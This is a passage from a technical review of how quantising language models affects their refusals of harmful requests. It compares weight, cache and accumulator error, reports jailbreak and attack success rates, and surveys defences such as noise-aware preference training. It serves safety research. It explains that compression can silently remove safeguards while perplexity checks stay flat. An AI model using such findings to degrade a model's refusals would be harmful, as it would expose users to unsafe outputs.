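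Scoring errors of a few points cannot explain the large losses under AWQ and GPTQ. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9 per cent of 11,470 labels. However, the builds differed in software as well as weights. The llama.cpp formats ran through Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. A difference in prompt formatting, like those Pape and colleagues found between inference engines, could also lower refusal.

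Kadadekar does not say which accumulator any of the three programs used. AWQ and GPTQ quantise only the weights here, so their kernels could add products as precisely as those of a 16-bit model. Without knowing whether they did, we cannot tell whether addition caused any of the 57 points.

### Audits that found little change

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ at six sampling temperatures. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses, roughly 2,000 for each of the 161 combinations tested.

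Attack success stayed the same or fell at 4 bits in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. Sampling was a bigger problem than quantisation. At a temperature of 1.0, up to 53 per cent of safety decisions changed in vulnerable models, even where average attack success hardly moved. Quantisation and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

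The two audits could both be right about the models they tested. Kadadekar's largest losses were in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and phi-2, and Prasad and Pal found their exception in a model that was already weak. But model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Kadadekar's AWQ build of Mistral-7B also lost 16 points. Prasad and Pal used different methods for their 8-bit and 4-bit builds, so any difference between the builds could come from the method, the number of bits or the kernel. Their results therefore can't be used to bound accumulation error.

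Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that quantisation could raise or lower a model's compliance with requests it should refuse, depending on the method. They gave Qwen3-4B 300 such requests from SORRY-Bench. It fulfilled 14.7 per cent in BF16, 13.3 per cent with 8-bit weights, 11.0 per cent with AWQ and 19.0 per cent with another 4-bit method. The increase over BF16 with that last method amounts to 13 prompts, and they report no significance test for it. On questions that invite the model to deceive someone, the rate for the same 4-bit build rose from 42.7 to 53.7 per cent.

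Their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seems to have degraded much more. Its fulfilment rate rose from 56.7 to 77.6 per cent at 4 bits, but 42 per cent of the 4-bit model's replies were incoherent by a test for repeated three-word sequences, compared with 3 per cent in BF16. It also solved only 9 per cent of programming problems, down from 41 per cent. A model in that state may fail to refuse without giving any useful help, so the 21-point rise is a poor measure of added danger. Agnihotri and colleagues ran everything on an A100 but do not say which accumulator they used.

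*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that W8A8 models (8-bit weights and activations) kept their safety, while W4A16 models (4-bit weights, 16-bit activations) tended to lose some. Since the W4A16 models had more precise activations, their 4-bit weights probably did more harm in this comparison than 8-bit multiplication did.

### Kaya's paired comparison

Kaya set out to explain why the audits disagree. In every comparison, Kaya sends the same prompts to a quantised build and its BF16 original, then counts the prompts on which only one of them complied. Kaya also tests an 8-bit build, whose weights are so close to the original that its overall refusal rate should not change. Any shift at 4 bits can then be compared with the 8-bit result.

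With eight tokens prefilled, the 8-bit builds changed most replies. Only 8 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B's and 7 per cent of Qwen3-4B's were identical to the original model's. Kaya reran the originals of two models and found no changes in 100 replies from each. The net shifts for the 8-bit builds were small, at +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points.

At 4 bits, two of the six shifts were significant, and they had opposite signs. The table gives the change in judged compliance in percentage points.

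| Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a prefilled opening | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Held-out jailbreaks | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. The 4-bit build alone complied with 68 of the 562 requests, and the original alone with 33. For Llama-3.2-3B, the original alone complied with 54 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, and the 4-bit build alone with 13. Llama's net change on the prefilled requests was zero because 52 labels changed in each direction.

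The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. The estimate from human labels is +19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide largely because Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful, so each labelled pair represents about 16 prompts. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave +11.0. All three methods give a shift in the same direction.

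The 4-bit Llama build also refused more of the harmless requests written in jailbreak style, 15.2 per cent compared with 9.5 per cent for the original. Its drop in compliance depended on how the reply began. When Kaya forced every reply to those jailbreaks to start with "Sure, here is", the difference between the builds nearly vanished.

4-bit storage may also have made Qwen3-4B more compliant. Its compliance with held-out jailbreaks rose by 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but compliance also rose by 10 points on an earlier set of 200 jailbreaks and by 3.8 points on SORRY-Bench. Its refusals of harmless requests written in jailbreak style fell from 21.0 to 12.4 per cent. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that 4-bit storage had no effect on this model.

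### The pattern and size of the rounding error

Kaya built models with artificial errors to test whether any change to Qwen2.5-3B's weights as large as the one caused by 4-bit rounding would push it toward compliance. If so, the shift would be a general weakness of the model and would have little to do with rounding.

For each weight matrix $W$, let $E$ be the 4-bit version minus the original. If 4-bit storage changes a weight from 0.365 to 0.4, the error is 0.035. A model with weights $W - E$ stores this weight as 0.33. Adding half the error to the original gives 0.3825, and adding twice the error gives 0.435. Shuffling reassigns the errors among the weights within each group of 64. The Gaussian builds replace the errors with normally distributed noise of the same total size in each row of the matrix.

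| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The mirror image is the most informative control because it is exactly the same size as the real error and affects the same weights. A model that becomes more compliant whenever it is disturbed should shift in the same direction under both. Instead, the estimates reversed, and the six random versions averaged close to zero in both models. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error, which would explain why audits of different builds disagree even about the same model.

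That conclusion is convincing about direction, but it does not show that rounding error is more harmful than other errors of its size. A 4-bit build may be just one draw from a wide range of possible outcomes. The six random Llama builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build lies only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with 2.8 for Qwen. Kaya's confidence intervals account for variation in prompts but not in random errors, and six draws are too few to tell how often a random error would produce a 10-point shift.

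Llama may also have some general tendency to refuse more when rounding-like errors disturb it. All three shuffled builds complied less, and their average drop was nearly half that of the real build. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered compliance by 16.0 points, more than the default format did, even though the two formats' errors had almost unrelated patterns (a cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same pattern). GPTQ lowered compliance by 5.2 points, but AWQ and Q4_K_M did not lower it (estimated changes of +1.0 and +2.5 points), so the tendency does not hold for every format.

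For Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ reproduced most of the shift (+4.8) and Q4_K_M did not (−1.2). Extra storage does not explain the difference, because an MLX build with the same 5.00 bits per weight as Q4_K_M shifted by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M still changed 15.8 per cent of Qwen's labels, but the changes roughly cancelled out.

These results come from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the direction of the shifts is weak evidence about any other model, although the method could apply to models of any size. The controls cover only two combinations of model and prompt set. Each prompt received one reply, generated without random sampling, and the main judge was a 4-bit Qwen model. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

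### Separating the weights from the kernel

One of Kaya's checks is directly relevant to accumulators. A 4-bit build changes both the weights and the kernel, because its kernel has to unpack the 4-bit numbers. Kaya avoided the kernel change by computing the rounded weights, $W + E$, and storing them in BF16. The resulting model has almost exactly the 4-bit build's weights but uses the kernel for unquantised models.

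The rebuild reproduced both shifts in compliance. Compliance rose by 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6.2 in the real build, and fell by 10.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 10.3. On 200 test prompts, the first token matched the real build's 100 per cent of the time for Qwen and 99.5 per cent for Llama. Most of each shift must therefore come from the stored weights. A small sample could have hidden this. In a first run with 150 prompts, the rebuilt Qwen model shifted by only 0.7 points while the real one shifted by 4.7, so Kaya repeated the test on all 562 prompts to resolve the difference.

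In 10.5 per cent of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end the reply and invented the user's next message. The same method ruled out the kernel as the cause, because the rate was still 8.5 per cent with the same weights unpacked to BF16.

Kaya also ran the unquantised models in both MLX and llama.cpp on the same computer. Compliance differed by 2.5 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, and neither difference was significant. The weights were held fixed, as a test of the accumulator requires, but both programs may accumulate at the same precision. Kaya states the chip, an Apple M2 Pro, but not the accumulator used in either program, and Kumaresan's measurements of Apple hardware covered the M4 Max. The results therefore constrain the size of the effect of switching between these kernels, but a much narrower accumulator could behave differently.

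The scaled builds allow a rough guess at what such an accumulator would do. Four-bit rounding changed the weights by about 9.4 per cent of their size in a typical matrix, which produces an error of similar relative size in a typical dot product. For 4,096 products of mixed sign, a 13-bit truncating accumulator has an error of about 0.2 per cent, or one forty-seventh as much. If the effect on refusal shrinks in proportion, the 7.2 points per unit of error that Kaya measured for Llama becomes

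$$\frac{0.2}{9.4} \times 7.2 \approx 0.15 \text{ percentage points}$$

This estimate also puts accumulation error below the storage error of Kaya's 8-bit builds, which would be around 0.55 per cent. A narrow accumulator could plausibly change individual labels without a detectable net shift, as those builds did, but on a smaller scale.

The estimate has two weak points. First, Kaya's smallest test used half the 4-bit error, so there is no direct evidence that the relationship stays proportional at one forty-seventh of the 4-bit error. Second, the loss of about 8 per cent for products of one sign is almost as large as the error from 4-bit weights. If the sums that matter for refusal consist of such products, the effect could be much larger than 0.15 points, and we could not predict its direction from the size alone.

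### Quantising only the attention cache

Besides the weights, a server stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, to avoid recomputing attention for the whole conversation at each step. For long conversations the cache can take up most of the memory, so servers often quantise it.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou left the weights at 16 bits and quantised only the keys and values. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. It excludes changes from compliance to refusal, but few of those are possible on 520 plainly harmful requests, nearly all of which the models refused before quantisation.

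Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, although its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. The number of bits at which refusal failed varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B already failed at 6 bits, and at 4 bits it lost 90.3 per cent of its refusals. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 per cent at 3 bits and 91.8 per cent at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-8B also did not fail until 2 bits.

Some of these failures are better described as general breakdowns. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity at 6 bits was 1,803 times the original, and anyone who looked at its output would have noticed. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 55 per cent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, but it also refused 85 per cent of safe prompts, up from 2 per cent, so it had mostly stopped distinguishing between the two. Mistral's failure at 4 bits is more worrying because the model otherwise seemed to work.

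The researchers attribute the differences to how quantisation affects individual channels, where a channel is one position in the key or value vector. Suppose one channel of a layer's keys ranges from −30 to 30 and another from −1.5 to 1.5. If both share a 4-bit scale, the steps are about 4 apart and every value in the second channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, the second channel has steps of about 0.2. A model that relies on channels with small ranges to recognise a harmful request would lose its refusals under the shared scale but keep most of them under separate scales.

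To test this, they quantised the cache of one layer to 3 bits, choosing the layer where this eliminated the most refusals. They then compared a shared scale with one scale per channel. The fourth column is calculated from the other two rates.

| Model | Layer | Refusals lost, shared scale | Refusals lost, separate scales | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 54.5% |
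| Mistral-7B | 3 | 34.2% | 7.9% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 33.3% | 4.2% | 87.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 19.6% | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 100% |

Separate scales removed at least half of the damage in every model, which is good evidence that sharing a scale with large channels degrades smaller ones that refusal needs. Some of the percentages are based on very few prompts. If the figures come from the study's own set of 63 prompts, as seems likely, Gemma's 100 per cent reduction means that about three lost refusals came back.

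The researchers also predict a second type of model, in which refusal depends on the large channels and separate scales do not help. They define this type by a reduction below 30 per cent, but all eleven of their models show reductions of at least 50 per cent, so this part of their account remains untested. The single-layer result also does not always hold for the whole model. In Llama-3.1-8B, quantising every layer with one scale per group of 64 channels made the loss of refusals worse than before, despite the 70 per cent reduction in the layer tested. The researchers attribute this to damage spread over many layers.

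Errors in the keys caused at least 76 per cent of the harm in eight of nine models. Keys determine the attention scores, so an error there can make the model attend to the wrong tokens. The rounding error in the keys was also 4 to 87 times larger than that in the values.

These experiments test storage error with the arithmetic held fixed. The software rounded the keys and values and immediately converted them back, so the attention kernel received numbers in the usual format and added their products as before. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about accumulators.

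The account by channel suggests that accumulation error might matter when the hardware adds up an attention score, because the same large channels could make truncation coarser. But truncation at 13 fractional bits is still far finer than 4-bit storage. Its last place is at most 1/4,096 of the largest product, while one step of the 4-bit scale is a seventh of the largest value. An attention kernel with FP8 inputs could lose small contributions to truncation, but far fewer than a 4-bit cache loses.

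A test with the serving program vLLM is closer to real deployments than the simulations but harder to interpret. Storing Qwen2.5-7B's cache in the FP8 format E5M2 turned 30.3 per cent of refusals into compliance, and E4M3 turned 7.1 per cent. An 8-bit cache with evenly spaced levels, simulated as in the main experiments, turned only 0.2 per cent. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* attributes the gap to the lower precision of FP8, which is plausible because E5M2 has 3 significant bits and E4M3 has 4. But a server may also use a different attention kernel when the cache is in FP8. Simulating E5M2 rounding with the original kernel would show how much of the 30.3 per cent is due to rounding.

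### Why perplexity misses lost refusals

Developers commonly check a quantised model by measuring its perplexity on ordinary text. Mistral's cache shows that this check can miss a large loss of refusals, and perplexity changed even less in the weight experiments. When Kaya applied half the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the log-likelihood it assigned to the original model's harmless replies fell by 0.005 nats per token, a perplexity ratio of 1.005, but compliance with jailbreaks changed by 5.8 points.

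Perplexity can also rise with little change in refusal. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity ratio of about 1.30 by the same measure, but its compliance with prefilled requests fell by only 0.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0 with a 3-bit cache, but only 1.7 per cent of its refusals flipped. High perplexity is a good reason to reject a build, but it does not show that refusal has failed.

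Other measures of quality predict safety no better. Kadadekar compared several with various measures of safety, giving 36 pairs. In every pair, quality and safety moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. This is what we would expect if quality and safety were unrelated, since with six models chance alone would produce such a split in any given pair about 97 per cent of the time. But the result does rule out the strong, consistent relationship that a developer would need in order to skip safety tests.

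The quality score, similarity to reference answers, was misleading in Kadadekar's most dramatic examples. In the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell by 62 points while the score rose by 8. *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same data, attributes that rise to degenerate, repetitive output. Someone reading the replies would probably have rejected this build. The GPTQ build of the 3-billion-parameter version is a better example of a hidden loss, because its refusal fell by 21 points with no change in the quality score.

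Perplexity averages the model's predictions over every token of a text, and few of those tokens involve a decision to refuse. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* adds a geometric argument. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared activation along the directions that control refusal, divided by the average over all directions. If quantisation noise is equally strong in every direction, then

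$$\text{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \cdot \text{SNR}_{\text{all}}$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With $\alpha = 0.01$, noise that is 1 per cent as strong as the activations overall is as strong as the signal along the refusal directions. Most predictions would survive, while the model could lose track of whether a request is harmful.

The researchers say that values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain how refusal can fail while perplexity stays flat. Their explanation depends on $\alpha$ being in that range, but this condition cannot hold equally for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals while its perplexity rose. Their per-channel results also show that real rounding error is stronger in some directions than others.

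The rounding rules that Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro compared by perplexity could therefore rank differently if the test counted refusals.

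## Ways to keep refusal intact

A developer can protect refusal by making the arithmetic more accurate, so that the quantised model computes nearly what the original did, or by changing the model so that it still refuses when the arithmetic is slightly wrong. Researchers have measured how the arithmetic methods below affect matrix errors, perplexity and answers to test questions, but not refusal, so their benefit to refusal is an inference from smaller errors.

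### Promotion and block summation

Promotion stops the narrow running sum from growing large. After the matrix unit has added a fixed number of products, the kernel adds the result to an FP32 total on the GPU's regular cores and restarts the narrow sum from zero. Promoting every 128 products, as DeepSeek does, cuts the average loss for 4,096 positive products from about 8 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

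A kernel could also promote after every instruction, that is, every 32 products. It would then have no running sum to make the truncation coarser, and the loss would fall to a few hundredths of a per cent at most. But the regular cores, which are much slower than the matrix unit, would have to do 128 additions per dot product instead of 32.

DeepSeek hides much of this overhead by alternating two groups of threads, so that one uses the matrix unit while the other promotes partial sums. Its FP8 format also has a separate scale for every 128 activations, and the regular cores must already multiply each partial sum by its scale, so promotion adds little work in a build that uses such scales. Promotion also leaves the stored model unchanged and requires no training data.

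Block summation shortens the chain of additions without needing a wider register. A single BF16 running sum of 4,096 ones stops growing at 256. If the kernel adds the ones in 64 groups of 64 and then adds the group totals, still in BF16, it gets exactly 4,096, because every multiple of 64 up to that point is a BF16 number. Both methods take 4,095 additions, but block summation also needs space for the group totals. Real products would not sum exactly, so kernels often add the group totals in a wider format.

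### Compensated summation

Compensated summation keeps the running sum narrow but stores what each addition loses in a second register. If $s$ is the running sum, $r$ the stored remainder and $p$ the next product, each step computes

$$y = p + r, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{round}(s + y), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = y - (s_{\text{new}} - s)$$

The next table shows compensation applied to the four products from the first section, again with three significant digits and rounding to nearest. Without compensation, the result was 120.

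| Product | Product plus remainder | New running sum | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 120 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 121 | −0.30 |
| 0.36 | 0.06 | 121 | 0.06 |

The answer is now 121, which differs from the true total of 121.06 by exactly the remainder, 0.06. With rounding to nearest, the worst-case error falls from about $Ku$ times the sum of the magnitudes to about $2u$ times that sum, so it hardly depends on the length of the list.

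The method needs four additions or subtractions per product instead of one. It also has to run on the regular cores, because a matrix unit does not output the bits it drops. A kernel could apply compensation only to the partial sums the unit outputs, but this would help very little on an H100. Adding 32 partial sums in FP32 causes an error of at most 0.0002 per cent of their summed magnitudes, and the much larger loss has already happened inside the unit. Compensation makes more sense where a kernel combines partial results in FP16, as the original MARLIN does.

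### Weights that cannot overflow the accumulator

An integer accumulator is exact until it overflows, so another approach is to choose weights that can never make it overflow. Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig (2023), in *A2Q*, derived the condition. A signed N-bit activation has a magnitude of at most $2^{N-1}$. If $w_i$ are the integer weights, no input can overflow a signed P-bit register as long as

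$$2^{N-1}\sum_i |w_i| \le 2^{P-1}-1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i |w_i| \le \frac{2^{P-1}-1}{2^{N-1}}$$

With 8-bit activations and a 16-bit register, the weights' magnitudes can sum to at most 255, so at least 3,841 of 4,096 weights would have to be zero.

A2Q enforces the limit during training. It represents the weights for each output as a direction and a total size, caps the size, and rounds every weight toward zero so that rounding cannot push the size above the cap. Colbert and colleagues tested it on image models, mainly for programmable chips whose designers can choose any accumulator width. It reduced chip resource use by up to 2.3 times on average compared with 32-bit accumulators, while keeping 99.2 per cent of the floating-point model's accuracy.

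Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *A2Q+*, relaxed the limit for weights that add up to zero. Shifting every activation by the same amount does not change the dot product of such weights, so only the width of the activations' range matters. The limit becomes

$$\sum_i |w_i| \le \frac{2^P-2}{2^N-1}$$

The gain of up to four times reported in the paper applies only to unsigned 1-bit activations. For 8-bit activations, the new limit is 256, which is about twice the old limit if the activations are unsigned and almost the same as the old limit if they are signed.

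Neither version suits a language model, which has long lists of weights and is expensive to retrain. Colbert, Franco and colleagues (2024), in *Accumulator-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Large Language Models*, presented a method called AXE that addresses both problems. It splits each list into tiles of, for example, 128 weights. A 16-bit register adds the products within a tile, and a wider register adds the tile totals. For a list of length $K$ in tiles of length $T$, the outer register needs

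$$P_{\text{outer}} = \lceil P_{\text{inner}} + \log_2 K - \log_2 T \rceil$$

bits. That is 21 bits for K = 4,096, so an ordinary 32-bit register is ample. Each tile also gets its own limit. With unsigned 8-bit activations, the positive weights in a tile can add up to 128 and the negative ones to −128. The average magnitude can therefore be as high as 2, which is a reasonable size for 4-bit weights that run from −7 to 7.

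AXE works inside existing quantisers that round one weight at a time and adjust the later ones to compensate for the error. It tracks how much of each limit remains and clips the next weight to fit. It also shrinks large weights slightly, since they would otherwise use up the limit early. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on reasoning questions with two such quantisers, GPFQ and OPTQ.

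| Version | GPFQ | OPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 model | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations, 32-bit accumulator | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| AXE, 16-bit accumulator in tiles of 128 | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations, 16-bit accumulator in tiles of 128 | 57.3% | 56.1% |

The last row prevents overflow simply by using smaller numbers, and AXE beats it with both quantisers.

The guarantee is useful for safety mainly because it covers every possible input. Libraries such as FBGEMM already use 16-bit inner accumulators on ordinary processors, which can nearly double the speed, and they typically switch the feature off if overflow is too common in testing. But a jailbreak prompt can look very unlike the test text and could cause overflows that the test never triggered.

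But AXE does this by changing the weights, so it replaces accumulation error with storage error. In Kaya's experiments, most of the change in refusal came from the stored weights. A model quantised with AXE could therefore have exact sums and still refuse less often than the original, and only a refusal test would detect the drop.

### Extra precision for a few sums

LAMP, which Budzinskiy and colleagues tested on attention scores in GPT-2 XL, avoids using a wide accumulator for every score. It recomputes a score in FP32 only if the factor given earlier, $2z(1-z)|y|$, is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, LAMP recomputes a score of 10 that has half the attention weight, because the factor is 5. It leaves a score of 5 with a weight of 0.001 unchanged, since the factor is only about 0.01.

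When LAMP recomputed 0.9 per cent of the scores in FP32, a simulated accumulator with BF16 precision came as close to the full FP32 model as an accumulator with three more bits for every score. Budzinskiy and colleagues calculate an average of 8.9 stored significand bits per score, compared with 10 for the uniform accumulator, but they assume that LAMP recomputes 8.3 per cent of the scores. At 0.9 per cent, the average would be 7.2 bits, so either the saving is larger than they say or the recomputation rate is higher than 0.9 per cent.

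No one can yet say how fast LAMP would run. The saving would come from packing several low-precision sums into one register, but Budzinskiy and colleagues know of no current accelerator that does this. The strict version also has to hold all the attention weights for a token in memory at once, which fast attention kernels avoid by working in blocks. Budzinskiy and colleagues propose a relaxed version as a step towards such kernels, and it lost a little accuracy in early tests.

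LAMP could in principle target refusal directly by evaluating how an error changes the refusal margin at the first token, rather than how it changes the attention weights. Budzinskiy and colleagues considered looking ahead through the rest of the network but rejected the idea because finding the right sums to recompute would be too demanding.

### Extra precision between operations

Better accumulators do not help if the next step rounds the result to 16 bits. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, argue that this rounding causes 16-bit models to give different answers on different GPUs. They inspected the compiled kernels on an A100 and found that the main ones add in FP32. They then ran a model entirely in FP32, rounding only the values passed between kernels. The more bits they kept, the fewer answers changed, although the arithmetic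 inside the kernels stayed the same.

This is good evidence about 16-bit models. It does not extend to native FP8 on an H100, because Zhu and colleagues assume that accumulation error is as small as FP32 allows, and the H100 keeps only 13 fractional bits when it accumulates FP8 products.

The HEAL method keeps more digits without using the slow FP32 cores for matrix multiplication. It splits each activation into two FP16 numbers. For example, FP16 would round 1.0004 to 1, so HEAL stores the missing 0.0004 in the second number, multiplied by 1,024 to make better use of FP16's range. The matrix unit multiplies both parts by the weights, and the kernel adds the results. HEAL stores attention keys and values as 16-bit integers with shared scales. This format takes up the same space as FP16 but usually preserves more digits. The residual stream stays in FP32.

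Zhu and colleagues tested HEAL on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems and counted the answers that differed from those of an FP32 run on an H100. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, with flip rates averaged over three types of GPU and times for an H100.

| Version | Changed answers | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.03% | 41.7 ms |
| HEAL, basic version | 1.36% | 47.5 ms |
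| HEAL, with more precise attention | 0.92% | 53.7 ms |
| HEAL, complete | 0.07% | 91.7 ms |
| TF32 | 2.11% | 114.8 ms |
| FP32 | 0.01% | 546.5 ms |

The basic version, which only keeps the residual stream in FP32 and switches matrix inputs from BF16 to FP16, seems to offer the best trade-off between fewer flips and running time. It removes five sixths of the flips and takes 14 per cent longer than BF16, while the complete version takes more than twice as long. Switching to plain FP16 lowers the flip rate to 3.84 per cent and takes no more memory than BF16.

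HEAL's test is limited as evidence about refusal by the subject of its questions and by its baseline, an FP32 run of the same model. Counting differences from that baseline measures whether the model behaves as its developer intended only if the stored weights are the developer's own. HEAL would more faithfully reproduce a 4-bit build's answers, including any harmful ones.

Batch-invariant kernels have a similar limitation, since they make replies repeatable but not more accurate. Zhu and colleagues add that these kernels work only within one combination of hardware and software. A model could give repeatable replies on each of two GPUs with different accumulators, yet refuse a request on one and answer it on the other.

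### Preference training with noise

QuadA, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, accepts that activations will be wrong and trains the model to refuse anyway. It modifies direct preference optimisation, a common form of safety tuning in which the model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt. If $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ the worse one, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\epsilon}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\epsilon}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\epsilon}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\epsilon}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

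Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a reference model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The superscript $\epsilon$, which QuadA adds, means that random noise disturbs the activations while the model computes these probabilities, so training pushes the model towards the better reply despite the noise.

The noise is added only to the first four to seven layers, where it had damaged refusal most, and at the level that had produced the most harmful replies in each model. Adding it to every layer raised perplexity without making the models safer. An extra loss term encourages the first layer to produce similar activations for different prompts, because noise had caused the activations for harmful prompts to spread out and mix with those for harmless ones.

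Zhang and colleagues trained ten models on 73,900 examples each and then disturbed their activations again. The table gives attack success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Trained without noise | Trained with noise 10% larger | QuadA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40.8% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.8% | 45.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71.5% | 52.8% | 0.8% |
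| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |

The QuadA column is impressive, but the column beside it is hard to understand. Training with noise only 10 per cent above the recommended level left Llama-3.1-8B with an attack success rate of 45.8 per cent. Yet the model trained at the recommended level held up against a range of noise levels afterwards, including larger ones. It is strange that a method so sensitive to the noise used in training is so little affected by noise added later. Someone should replicate this result before relying on it.

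QuadA also made the models much more resistant to jailbreaks. A puzzle-based attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 75.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 58.4 per cent after ordinary preference training on the same data and 0.2 per cent after QuadA. This suggests that the training widened the refusal margin in general. It could also mean that the model now refuses more requests of every kind, which would not show up in perplexity, the measure of usefulness that Zhang and colleagues use.

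The noise in these tests had a mean of zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 21 per cent of a typical activation, roughly a hundred times the 0.2 per cent error estimated for a 13-bit accumulator with products of both signs. If accumulation error acts like noise, QuadA should handle it easily. But truncation can also pull a sum toward zero, by 8 per cent when all the products have the same sign, and the training does not prepare the model for such a consistent bias.

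Running a QuadA model takes no more resources than running any other, but the developer has to find the most harmful noise level for each model and repeat the preference training. A third party that downloads and compresses a finished model usually has neither the data nor the budget for that.

### Quantising with a contrastive loss

Third parties could more easily use alignment-aware quantisation, which builds safety into the quantisation step. Ordinary quantisers are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs and treat all errors alike. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also use the base model, from before safety tuning, as an example of what the quantised model should avoid.

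Their method leaves the weights $W$ alone at first and looks for a matrix $T$ that makes them easier to quantise. Since

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

the change has no effect at full precision, but it alters which rounding errors occur when the quantiser rounds $WT$ and $T^{-1}X$ to 4 bits. The method chooses $T$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{quantised}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{quantised}})$$

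KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the quantised model toward the safety-tuned one, using only the 500 tokens that the tuned model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the base model, using only the 500 tokens on which the tuned and base models differ most. Without these restrictions, a large $\alpha$ made perplexity explode. This is unsurprising, because the second term has no upper limit and the quantiser can keep lowering the loss by making the model less like the base model in any way at all.

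Wee and colleagues compared the method with OSTQuant, which uses the same kind of transformation without the contrastive loss. The scores are accuracy on SafetyBench, with 4-bit weights and activations.

| Model | Base model, FP16 | Tuned model, FP16 | OSTQuant | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
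| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The loss term recovered about half of what OSTQuant had lost on Llama-3.1-8B, and a tenth on Qwen2-7B. Adding it increased the time to quantise Llama-2-7B on one A100 from 22 to 26 minutes, and the finished model runs at the same speed.

SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions about safety. A model can pick the safe answer and still give harmful instructions when asked, so these scores are not evidence about refusal. The calibration data is also a concern because it consists of 128 Wikipedia passages, on which the tuned and base models probably differ more in style than in anything related to harm. Calibrating on harmful requests and counting refusals would be a more direct test, but the method would then need safety data.

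### Repairing or protecting particular weights

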